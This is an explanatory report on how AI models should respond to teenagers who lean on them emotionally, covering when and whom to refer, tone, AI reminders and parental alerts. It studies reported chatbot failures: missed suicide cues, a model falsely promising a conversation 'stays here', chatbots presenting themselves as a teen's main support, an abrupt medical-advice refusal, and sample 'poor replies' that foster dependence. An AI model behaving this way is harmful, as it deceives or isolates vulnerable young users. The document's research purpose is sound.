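### Matching the response to the kind of reliance

An assistant has little reason to discourage students from using it for homework help, provided they learn something. ChatGPT for Teens can notice when a student seems to be shortcutting an assignment and redirect them to step-by-step questions. The main danger is that the student doesn't learn the material, although they may also miss some contact with classmates they would otherwise have asked.

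The assistant should encourage a user to rehearse a hard conversation because rehearsing prepares her to talk to someone. It should help her choose a time for the real conversation and, if she returns, ask how it went. By the sixth rehearsal, she may be practising to put the conversation off, so the assistant should gently ask whether she is ready to have it.

Comfort on one bad night is also fine. If she comes back for it every night, the assistant should keep comforting her but mention the pattern and ask who else knows how she has been feeling.

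A user who confides only in a chatbot has the most to gain from other people, but she could be left with no one to confide in if the assistant pushes her away. The assistant should help her find one person she can talk to before it tries to reduce her use. If home is unsafe, that person might be a school counsellor or an online mentor. If there are signs of illness or danger, the assistant should refer her to someone sooner, but stay supportive while she makes contact.

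For a general assistant, the best default is therefore to support users while helping them find other support, and to hand over to a person quickly when a user may be ill or in danger. The case for keeping minors out is strongest for companion apps that pose as romantic partners or best friends, and for the youngest users. Teenagers without a safe adult have the strongest case for access, and the assistant should never make its help conditional on telling a parent. No trial has compared the four approaches, so designers have to choose partly by considering who would suffer if they chose wrong.

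| Position | Likely error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors off companion chatbots or emotional uses | Removes support without replacing it, or drives users to give a false age | Teenagers without a safe adult, and those who end up in the adult version |
| Hand over to people quickly | Treats ordinary sadness as a clinical problem and ends the conversation too soon | Teenagers with everyday troubles, and those whom people have already let down |
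| Give support while building up other support | Comforts the user so well that she never acts on the suggestions | Lonely teenagers who return every night, and those whose illness the assistant misses |
| Preserve access and choice | Mistakes a habit the user can't stop for a free choice | Younger users, and teenagers already dependent on a companion app |

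## Deciding when to suggest a person, and which person

An assistant that supports young users and helps them find other support still has to decide when to suggest a person. The 14-year-old with the group chat can wait until morning to talk to her sister, but a boy who has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance. No trial has compared rules for the cases in between. Clinicians' safety criteria and research on why young people avoid help do support a procedure with four levels, from an everyday upset to immediate danger.

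### What a badly timed referral costs

A referral that comes too early can end the conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on interviews with ten mental health professionals and six people who used chatbots for support. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than when he was young. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to what he had told it. One clinician warned that a person who already feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes similar reactions to scripted crisis-line messages.

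These few users seem to be adults, but a 13-year-old with an everyday problem could easily react the same way.

Chatbots also refer too late. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, based on clinician-written cases. When the simulated teenager only hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. A system prompt based on OpenAI's U18 Principles reduced many other failures but not this one. When the teenager had recently self-harmed, the chatbots failed to check for injury and suicidal intent in about three-quarters of cases. The researchers counted a case as failed if the chatbot failed in any version of it, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong is probably lower.

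Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying. In the opening exchange, that reasoning left out only 1% of the details clinicians had flagged, but in 30% of cases it mentioned the detail without treating it as a risk. Replies failed 58% of the time when the reasoning treated a detail as a risk but left out some of the required steps, and 14% of the time when it included them all. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, but the gap is a good reason to tie each cue to a specific action.

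Waiting may also make a young person harder to persuade. Baldofski, Scheider and colleagues (2024), in *Intentions and barriers to help-seeking in adolescents and young adults*, surveyed 9,509 German pupils with an average age of 15. Compared with pupils without depressive symptoms, those with mild symptoms were more willing to seek help and those with severe symptoms were less willing, although more of the severe group had sought help before. The study surveyed each pupil only once, so it can't show that willingness falls as depression deepens, but the results suggest raising the idea of help while symptoms are still mild.

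### Why young people do not ask for help

Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen (2010), in *Perceived barriers and facilitators to mental health help-seeking in young people*, reviewed 22 studies of people aged roughly 12 to 25. Thirteen of these let young people describe the obstacles in their own words. Stigma came up in ten of the thirteen, and worries about confidentiality and trust in six. Trouble recognising symptoms and a wish to manage alone each came up in five.

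A newer review, *Why do children and adolescents (not) seek and access professional help* (Radez, Reardon and colleagues, 2020), leaves out studies that covered only young adults. Stigma or embarrassment was reported as an obstacle in 76% of the studies it included, too little knowledge of mental health or of services in 53%, a wish to cope alone in 39% and concerns about confidentiality in 28%. Both reviews count studies, so they show how often studies report an obstacle, not how many teenagers face it.

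Each obstacle to seeking help calls for a different response from the assistant. Gulliver and colleagues describe a study in which distressed young people kept changing their idea of "normal" as they felt worse, which let them put off asking for help. An assistant can ask such a user to compare how they feel this week with how they felt a month ago. If a boy dreads being seen outside the counsellor's office, it can suggest an email or a text line.

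A teenager who wants to manage alone may accept help if she stays in charge of it. Radez and colleagues found that young people were more likely to seek help when they saw it as their own choice, and less likely when the choice seemed to be a parent's or teacher's. The assistant should therefore offer her a choice of people and let her reject all of them.

Past experience of getting help can make young people more or less willing to seek it again. In the 2010 review, good experiences encouraged young people in all three studies that asked what helps, while the newer review also found studies in which past experience put them off. *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours* covers a Canadian survey of pupils aged 11 to 15, which recorded the belief that "nothing will help" and a fear of coercion. If a counsellor once rang a girl's mother without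 warning her, the assistant needs that information before it suggests another counsellor.

### Asking what is in the way

Chatbots rarely ask users why they turn down help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user of unstated age disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. All 17 chatbots recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 later replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of them.

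The chatbots that gave up soonest on suggesting a person were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Gemini 3.7 Flash was more persistent, but once the user changed the subject, it almost never asked whether they were safe.

A simulated 16-year-old in SAFE-Teen had nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them. In their first message, they said they feared that telling their therapist would lead to another family meeting and more medication. Claude Sonnet 5.5 began well by suggesting that they ask the therapist what would stay private. After the teenager repeatedly refused, the model told them they probably had post-traumatic stress disorder and wrongly promised that the conversation "stays here".

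If a user refuses to talk to the person the assistant suggests, the assistant should ask once what makes it difficult, then suggest a different person or an easier way to reach the first one. How often it returns to the subject should depend on the danger. It can accept a girl's refusal to discuss a quarrel with her sister, but it should keep bringing up help with a user who intends to die that night until they are safe, as the clinicians' criteria in SAFE-Teen require. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be in cases between these extremes.

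### The four levels

| Level | Cues | What the assistant does | Whom it suggests | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday upset | A quarrel, a bad mark or a break-up, while the user still sleeps, eats and sees people | Listens and helps with the problem | A friend, sibling or parent, mentioned lightly | Whenever suits the user |
| Problem that persists or recurs | The same trouble on several days, or no improvement after two weeks | Points out the pattern, asks who else knows and helps the user prepare | A parent or another trusted adult, or a school counsellor | Within a few days |
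| Signs of a disorder or of abuse | Self-harm, barely eating, hearing voices; injuries, threats, sexual contact or fear of someone at home | Asks whether the user is safe now, and does not diagnose or investigate | A clinician and a safe adult; for abuse, a safe adult outside the home, a child helpline or child protection services | The same day |
| Immediate danger | Intent to die, an overdose or serious injury, violence under way, nowhere safe to sleep | Gives the emergency route at once and keeps talking | Emergency services or a crisis line, and the nearest safe adult | Now |

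For an everyday upset, the assistant should help before it suggests a person. Neugnot-Cerioli gives a sample reply to a teenager whose best friend is jealous of her other friends. The reply suggests what to say to the friend and how to set a boundary, and mentions a trusted adult only in case the teenager feels stuck. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* similarly advises companies to treat emotional conversations as "on-ramps to human connection" and suggest ways to have the same conversation with friends, family or counsellors.

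The second level is the easiest to miss because no single message looks alarming. OpenAI's published summary of the U18 Principles covers risky conversations and imminent danger but sets no threshold for an ordinary problem that keeps coming back. Two weeks is a reasonable limit, based on *Development of mental health first aid guidelines*, in which experts advised professional help for children who had not improved two weeks after a traumatic event, compared with four weeks for adults. For milder problems, such as a quarrel, the assistant should suggest talking to a trusted adult at that point, though not necessarily a clinician. If it has no memory of earlier conversations, it can ask how long the problem has been going on.

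At the third level, the assistant has to ask about safety without interrogating the user. The clinicians who helped design SAFE-Teen disagreed about how far a chatbot should probe for risks that the user hasn't raised. One or two direct questions are probably enough to decide what to do next. Under their criteria for abuse, the chatbot should respond without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a route to protection that the teenager can use. It should not leave her to confront the abuser or rescue a younger brother by herself.

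Clinicians ask more specific questions to tell the third level from the fourth. One clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* asks suicidal patients whether they have a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out and whether they have tried before. Her concern rises with each yes. If a user describes a plan and then writes "jk", the assistant should keep treating the danger as real until it has good reason to think otherwise.

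### Choosing the person

The assistant should start by asking a young user who has helped her before. It then needs to find out whether that person is safe to tell. A kind uncle is a poor choice if he repeats everything to the father she is afraid of. The assistant also needs to know when she can reach the person. If her favourite teacher is away until Thursday and she is frightened tonight, she needs someone she can talk to tonight as well.

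Many young people will choose a friend, and *If you don't actually care for somebody, how can you help them?* notes that they often prefer friends and family to professionals. For everyday troubles, a friend may be the best person to suggest, since she knows everyone involved and will be at school the next day. But according to *Mental health literacy and stigma among culturally and linguistically diverse adolescents*, adolescents are not equipped to manage one another's mental health, and the paper left "a close friend" off its list of recommended helpers for a teenager with a mental health problem.

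A 14-year-old who learns that her friend is cutting herself may promise to keep it secret and then lie awake wondering whether she should have. At the two upper levels, the assistant should therefore suggest that a friend keep the user company, for example by walking with them to the counsellor's office, and make clear that an adult has to know.

The assistant should also help the user choose a second and third person in case the first is busy or reacts badly. School staff are often a good second choice because they see the user most days and cost nothing. In one Australian survey covered by both reviews, half of pupils said a psychologist would be too expensive. But schools close at night and during holidays, when a child helpline such as Childline in the UK or Kids Help Phone in Canada may be the only service open. A doctor or therapist is the right choice for symptoms, but an appointment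 may take weeks, and the user needs someone to talk to in the meantime.

### When a parent is the source of harm

If a user says that her father hits her, the assistant should not send her to him or assume that her mother is safe. The mother may be afraid of him or may tell him what their daughter said. The assistant can ask whether there is an adult outside the home who has taken her side before, such as a grandmother or a friend's mother.

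The assistant should also consider who can see her phone. A father who reads her messages may find both the chat and the text to her grandmother, so a conversation at school may be safer than anything in writing. Any notice the company sends to a linked parent could also alert him.

### When telling someone could expose the user

A 16-year-old who is gay or transgender may need help with sleeplessness or low mood without wanting to explain the cause. The assistant can suggest telling a school nurse about a month of poor sleep and leaving out the cause until the teenager knows how she reacts. If the teenager wants to talk about being gay or transgender, the assistant can ask who already knows and how they reacted.

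School staff can't always keep what a pupil tells them private. Laws in some US states require them to tell parents if a pupil asks to use a different name or pronouns. A user considering such a request should first find out what the school would have to pass on. A specialist helpline, such as the Trevor Project in the United States, lets him talk to someone who doesn't know his family.

### When the user says there is nobody

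When a young user says she has "nobody" to talk to, she can mean that nobody is awake, that nobody has understood so far, or that there really is nobody. The assistant can find out by asking specific questions, such as whether any teacher has ever been kind to her or who would notice if she missed a week of school. The suicidal patients in the hospital trial could name several caring adults when asked, so a user who first says "nobody" may also be able to name someone.

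Some young users will have no one they trust. When a user says so, the assistant should accept her answer and stop searching, because each further question reminds her that she is alone. A helpline volunteer or school counsellor can help without already knowing her. Radez and colleagues found that many young people dislike telling personal things to a stranger, so she may prefer a text line to a phone call. The assistant should keep talking to her in the meantime.

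### When an adult knew and did nothing

A teenager who told a teacher about her stepfather and saw nothing change has good reason to doubt the next adult. The assistant should believe her and ask what she said and what happened next. The teacher may have misunderstood a vague hint, made a report that nobody told her about, or decided to stay out of it.

If a young user tells a member of staff about a problem and that person doesn't act, the user can try them again in plainer words, as long as the problem is not dangerous. In a case of abuse, the user shouldn't have to wait for that person to decide. The assistant should suggest another member of staff that day, and a child helpline or child protection services if the second person doesn't act either.

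Whether an adult must report suspected child abuse depends on the place and the job. In the United States, teachers, doctors and counsellors generally must, and some states extend the duty to every adult. Other countries impose narrower duties or rely on professional guidance, and helplines set their own rules for when they will break confidentiality. The assistant therefore can't promise that a counsellor will keep a secret, and it shouldn't say that the counsellor will call the authorities.

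The assistant can tell the user that some adults have to report certain things, and that she can ask which before she gives details. Some users will then say less, but a girl who learns of the duty only after she has spoken may never confide in an adult again. One study in the newer review found that young people feared being taken away from their parents. The assistant can truthfully explain that a report leads first to questions and does not by itself remove a child from home.

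### A 15-year-old who doesn't want to go home

On Monday evening, a 15-year-old boy tells the assistant that his parents have been shouting about money. This is an everyday upset, so the assistant listens, asks how he is coping and mentions that his older cousin might understand. On Wednesday his parents fight again, and the assistant asks whether anyone else knows what the evenings are like.

By Thursday, he has described three fights in four days, and the case moves to the second level. The assistant points out the pattern and asks whether anyone gets hurt and whether he is ever afraid. He says it is only shouting. When the assistant asks who has helped before, he thinks of his aunt, who lives twenty minutes away, and decides to message her at the weekend. His form teacher is his second choice.

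A boy writes to the assistant from his school library at four o'clock on Friday, saying he doesn't want to go home any more. He might be dreading another noisy evening, but he might also be afraid of a beating, planning to run away or thinking about suicide. The assistant should ask whether he is safe where he is and what he thinks will happen if he goes home. If his answer leaves any doubt, it should ask directly whether someone has hurt him and whether he is thinking of hurting himself.

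Suppose he just can't face the noise. The case stays at the second level, but contacting the aunt can't wait until the weekend. He could ring her now, ask to have dinner at her house, and let a parent know where he is.

If his father hit him last night, the case is at the third level, and the assistant no longer suggests talking to his father. Some staff are probably still in the building, so the assistant suggests finding the counsellor or his form teacher before he leaves. His aunt becomes the second choice and a child helpline the third. If he says he told the counsellor last month and nothing happened, the assistant suggests the form teacher instead.

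It is an emergency if his father has made threats about tonight, or if he plans to sleep outside or intends to kill himself. The assistant immediately gives him the emergency number and urges him to stay in the library with other people while he calls. If he refuses because the police might take his little sister away, the assistant addresses that fear as honestly as it can and offers a helpline, where he can often ask what would happen without giving his name. In the United States, the National Runaway Safeline also takes calls from young people who are only thinking of leaving.

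When he next opens the app, the assistant should ask whether he reached anyone. If his aunt didn't pick up, they move on to the next person on his list.

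## Wording the suggestion and setting the assistant's tone

The 14-year-old with the group chat will have read several of the assistant's replies before it suggests talking to her older sister. She may ignore the advice if those replies were cold, or wonder why she needs her sister if they sounded like a best friend's.

### Two chatbots answer the same complaint

The most direct evidence on tone comes from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 pairs in the United States, each with one parent and one adolescent aged 11 to 15. Everyone read, in random order, two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

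One chatbot used a relational style, speaking as a caring companion. It told the student "I hate that happened to you", said it cared, and promised to listen at any time. The other used a transparent style, offering support while being clear that it was an AI. It said AI doesn't experience feelings, described what "many students" feel, and mentioned research on teamwork. GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations, which were 175 and 179 words long. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group again, and in both conversations the student decided to try the next day.

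The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5, and the relational one had the higher average on every measure.

| Average rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Among adolescents, 66.8% said they would rather chat with the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% thought them equally good. Among parents choosing for their child, the shares were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Including the 31 adolescents in that group lowers the relational chatbot's share among adolescents to about 60%.

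Parents may have been more cautious partly because of how their answer choices were worded. According to the paper's supplement, parents chose between chatbots labelled "best-friend" and "helper", while adolescents chose between Chatbot A and Chatbot B. The "best-friend" label may well have made parents hesitate to choose that chatbot.

Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational style reported worse family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10). The adolescents themselves reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not clearly differ.

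The adolescents who chose the relational style were close to average on family relationships and anxiety. The 35 or so who chose the transparent style were more unusual, as they were less anxious than most and got on better with their families. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents, but it is equally plausible that the transparent style satisfies mainly the adolescents who need it least.

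A larger limit of the experiment is that the adolescents didn't chat with either chatbot. They read two short conversations written for the study, in a survey that took about 15 minutes, so the results can't show whether either style leads to dependence. The adolescents also weren't asked whether they would have followed the advice. And because the two styles differ in many ways, the lower ratings for the transparent chatbot could come from its statement about feelings or from its stiff talk of "students your age".

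### Whether the transparent style was as helpful

Kim and colleagues' averages don't support their claim well that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful. The gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust, which they treat as a real difference. If the claim is right, designers could drop the relational style without making the assistant seem less helpful.

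Their claim rests on a significance test that gave P = 0.082 for helpfulness, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, and this result depends on what the analysis adjusts for. In the supplement, the helpfulness gap is significant after adjustment for use of companion apps, or for a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, but not after adjustment for how often the adolescent uses ChatGPT, for any use of AI chatbots, or for an autism diagnosis. The trust gap is significant in the same analyses and not in the others, so there is little reason to accept one gap and dismiss the other.

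The adolescents therefore probably found the transparent chatbot a little less helpful. This may be due to its wording, since a chatbot can be honest about what it is without sounding stiff and impersonal.

### Why warmth helps a referral and may also undermine it

A girl who thinks the chatbot has understood her quarrel has more reason to take seriously its suggestion that she talk to her sister. But the chatbot's warmth may also make it a more attractive alternative to her sister. Nobody has tested either effect on referrals among adolescents, and the evidence from other users is mixed.

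*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of companion chatbot users, found that more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. But people who disclosed more to a chatbot they used for companionship had lower wellbeing. This may only mean that people with more troubles have more to disclose.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, but people who saw it as more human reported that the chats had more effect on how they dealt with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The trial is evidence against the idea that any human-like chatbot is addictive, although three weeks of assigned chatting is much less compelling than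 a friendship a teenager has chosen.

The dilemma is easier to resolve if a designer separates attention to the user from claims about the chatbot. "Feeling ignored is the worst", a line from the relational script, is sympathetic and claims nothing about the chatbot. "I've got your back no matter what happens" is a promise a chatbot can't keep, because it won't be in the classroom. To check whether a draft reply is attentive, a designer can delete every sentence about the chatbot's feelings or loyalty and see whether the rest responds to this user or could have been sent to any unhappy teenager.

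A teenager could still grow attached to a chatbot that never mentions feelings of its own, since attachment in the British trial with adults peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

### OpenAI's rules on romance and feelings

OpenAI has written part of this distinction into its rules for teenagers. The first version of the U18 Principles, from December 2025, barred ChatGPT from acting as a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend or describing physical intimacy with them, even in fiction, as CW Pakistan reported. In August 2026, OpenAI added that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

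The rule on romance is the easiest to follow. The rule on feelings affects far more replies because many everyday polite phrases imply feelings, such as "I'm so glad you told me" and "I'm worried about you". The chatbot can easily say "Thanks for telling me" and "What you've described sounds serious" instead. The second replacement is also better advice because it directs the girl's attention to her situation rather than the chatbot's supposed state of mind.

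What counts as encouraging dependence varies with the user. "Come back any time" is ordinary courtesy to a student who has finished her chemistry, but saying it to a girl who has just lost her friends encourages her to spend the next night talking to the assistant too.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) includes an example that is a useful test of the newer rules. In it, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model's reply thanks the user and says it is glad they enjoy the conversations. It says the model's role is to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond a screen. It offers to be there "anytime", says the user deserves connection with others too, and asks what makes talking to the model feel easier or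 better than talking to people.

The final question is the best part of the reply because each answer leads to a different suggestion. One teenager will answer that her friends laugh at her, another that he stammers, and a third that everybody at home is always busy. Praising people in general is less useful, because the user has just said that people are the problem and the reply doesn't mention anyone in particular.

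OpenAI wrote this example for users of any age, ten months before its newer rules for teenagers. With a 14-year-old, it would now be out of place for the assistant to say it is glad, and questionable for it to offer to be there at any time. A better reply might be: "Typing can be easier, because nobody's watching your face while you say it. Has talking to someone gone badly lately, or is it more that there's no one around?" If she says her friends laughed at her, the assistant can ask who didn't laugh.

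In the same post, OpenAI reports that clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from its new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Its automated tests rated 97% of the new model's replies as following its guidelines, up from 50% for the previous version. Those models are now old. The figures also describe only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone then spoke to a friend. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often differ about what makes a good reply.

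### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

Some laws and policies require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The argument is that users who forget this may expect care that software can't give. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends that chatbots which invite personal disclosures make clear that they are not people, have no feelings and cannot replace human care. Research on children offers some support for this. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which children who learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities saw it as less human, but also felt less close to it and trusted it less. That loss of trust is a drawback if the robot or chatbot is about to suggest a person to talk to.

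In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health and communication researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against reminding users that they're talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that reminders won't do much for people who chose a chatbot knowing what it was. A reminder could also add to the distress of someone already isolated. A lonely boy who has just told a chatbot about his day because he has no one else to tell may take "I'm not a real person" to mean that no one was listening.

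According to the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think a reminder may lead people to disclose more. A user who thinks "it's only a machine" may type things that lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

These are predictions, offered as reasons to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). Still, the first argument fits what teenagers have written on Reddit, where some felt guilt or grief over companions they knew were artificial. Reminders can correct the false belief that a companion is not artificial, but many attached users already know that it is.

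An assistant should therefore say that it is an AI when that is useful. It should answer honestly if a user asks whether it is human or whether it misses her, and correct her if she worries about hurting its feelings. It can also give its limits as a practical reason to involve somebody else, as in "I'm an AI, so I can't sit with you at lunch. Is there anyone who could?" Where the law requires frequent reminders that the assistant is an AI, and allows a permanent on-screen label instead, the label may do less harm than interrupting a user while she is confiding something. OpenAI already uses product cues to tell teenagers that ChatGPT is an AI.

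### What happened when apps asked about obstacles

Two randomised trials tested whether software can persuade people in crisis to contact a human service. Neither used a modern chatbot or focused on under-18s, but both measured outcomes that were closer to contacting a service than ratings of tone are.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), studied Koko, an app on which users helped one another with stressful thoughts. In August and September 2017, classifiers and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or abuse. Koko didn't record ages, but users in a separate survey were 18 on average.

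All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. About half then kept using the app as usual. A simple bot asked the others, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer saw a menu of common reasons for not using the services and could tap any reason to get a short reply. For example, a user who feared that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

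The most common reason was "I just want to chat", which 53.1% chose. 42.5% didn't want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% didn't trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone. Users are likely to give an assistant the first reason often, because it already offers the chat they want. A text-based crisis service comes closest to what these users are asking for.

Koko sent everyone a follow-up question at least five hours later, asking whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41.3% of users replied. If everyone who didn't reply is counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one more person using a service for every 23 who got the extra questions. Users reported their own use of the services, and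 one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar approach on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Their 1,222 participants were aged 16 or over, had severe suicidal thoughts, and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Each chose a reason for not contacting it from a list, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read general advice, while the other half read a message written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

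Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked through to the helpline at the end, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people who read the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

A click is better evidence than a person's memory of seeking help, but it doesn't prove that they reached anyone, and it misses people who called the next day. The trials may also disagree because they compared different things. On Koko, only one group had to think about whether they would use the services and what was stopping them, whereas both groups in the Dutch trial had to name an obstacle. If being asked about obstacles helps more than reading a response to them, the Dutch trial couldn't have detected it. Jaroszewski and colleagues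 raise a similar possibility, and found that it made no difference which obstacles people read about.

That explanation is a guess, but it is easy to act on. After suggesting the sister, an assistant can ask the girl how likely she is to talk to her. Among Koko users, 69.0% of those who answered "very likely" reported using a service, compared with 43.3% of those who did not give that answer, so a doubtful answer is a good reason to change the plan before she leaves the chat.

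### From the first reply to the next day

The following order suits a problem that isn't an emergency. No trial has tested it as a whole.

1. **Acknowledge what happened**, using a detail from the user's message so that the reply could only be meant for her.
2. **Help with the immediate problem.** A girl who wants to send an angry message at one in the morning needs help with the message first.
3. **Ask about people**, beginning with those she has already mentioned.
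4. **Agree on one person and a time.** "Your sister, on the way to school" is easier to act on than "someone soon". Then ask how likely she is to do it.
5. **Draft the first sentence** in her own style, and include what she wants from the listener.
6. **Rehearse once**, preferably aloud, and prepare for the reply she dreads most.
7. **Ask later how it went**, when she next opens the app.

The fifth step can also ease the fear that asking for help will automatically involve caregivers, which Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) gives as one reason young people avoid in-person services. A girl writing to a school counsellor could start by asking what the counsellor would have to pass on.

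Older adolescents may need less direction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they trusted the relational chatbot slightly less than younger adolescents did, and found the transparent one slightly less helpful. These correlations were weak, but a 17-year-old may well find a drafted opening line patronising and prefer to be asked what she plans to say.

### The group chat, answered badly and well

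The table follows the 14-year-old through five messages and gives two possible replies to each.

| What she writes | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her friends have a new group chat without her, and she found out from a screenshot. | "I hate that they did this to you. You deserve better friends. I'm always here for you." | "A screenshot is a horrible way to find out. Do you know why they made it, or are you still guessing?" |
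| She has no idea why, and she wants to post something furious in the old chat. | "Your anger is completely valid! Want me to help you write something they won't forget?" | "Write the furious version here if it helps, but maybe don't send it tonight. Asking one of them tomorrow might get you a real answer: 'I saw there's a new chat. Did something happen?'" |
| She can't ask, because they'll all think she's needy. | "I would never think that about you. You can tell me anything." | "Asking one person is less scary than asking all of them. Is there anyone in the group you still trust? Or someone outside it you could talk to first?" |
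| Maybe her sister, but her sister will make a big thing of it, and chatting here is easier. | "I'm so happy you feel safe with me. We'll get through this together." | "It can be easier to type to an AI. But I won't be around at school tomorrow if it's a bad day, and she might be. You could tell her at the start not to make it a big thing. When could you get her alone?" |
| On the walk to school, but she doesn't know how to start. | "Just speak from the heart! And come straight back to tell me everything." | "How about: 'Can I tell you something, and you just listen? They made a chat without me.' Change it until it sounds like you, say it out loud once, then get some sleep." |

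Each poor reply sounds kind on its own, and many teenagers would probably rate it highly. Together, the replies repeat the pattern in Juliana Peralta's conversations with Hero, in which the chatbot compared itself favourably with her friends. The first reply condemns the user's friends based on only her side of the story, although she has to sit next to them in the morning. The third responds to her fear of seeming needy by saying that the chatbot thinks well of her, which doesn't address what her friends think. The fourth ignores her mention of her sister. The last encourages her to talk to someone, but presents the chatbot as waiting to hear about it.

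The better replies start with the screenshot because it was the detail that hurt. The assistant doesn't mention other people's help until the third reply, after it has dealt with the angry message. It then asks an open question, and the user thinks of her sister herself. She raises her objection without being given a list of possible obstacles, and the assistant responds with something she can say to her sister. It mentions being an AI once, to explain why her sister could help. The last reply asks no question, so it doesn't prompt her to keep typing.

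This version could still fail. The assistant should have asked whether her sister is friends with one of the girls, because that would make the plan a bad one. It also didn't ask how likely she was to go through with the plan. If she had sounded unsure, that would have been worth asking instead of advising her to say the line aloud. If she had written that she didn't want to wake up tomorrow, the assistant should have dropped the sequence and asked directly whether she was thinking about suicide.

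The next afternoon she opens the app to ask about a chemistry problem. The assistant can help with the chemistry and then ask whether she managed to talk to her sister. If she did, it can ask whether she has decided what to say to her friends. If she didn't, it can ask what got in the way and whether this evening would be easier. The greeting "I've been thinking about you all day!" would be false, and it would make her feel she owed the chatbot a report.

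## Alerting a parent or another adult

When an assistant suggests that a teenager talk to her sister, she decides whether to do it. An alert takes part of that decision away from her, because the company contacts an adult itself. A quarrel among friends should never trigger an alert. The case for alerts comes from users such as Adam Raine, whose parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages and that nobody told them. But an alert can also scare a teenager into silence or inform the person she is afraid of.

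### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

OpenAI launched parental alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam's parents sued. The alerts work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. A parent invites the teenager by text or email, or the teenager invites the parent, and the person invited accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and either side can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent.

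OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the company alerts parents when a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. Software looks for signs of this, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted from the start that some alerts would be mistaken, because it would rather alert a parent needlessly than stay silent.

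The message to the parent gives the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it doesn't include the conversation, and OpenAI won't provide a transcript afterwards. The company advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judging, and help the teenager contact a trusted person, a professional, or a helpline.

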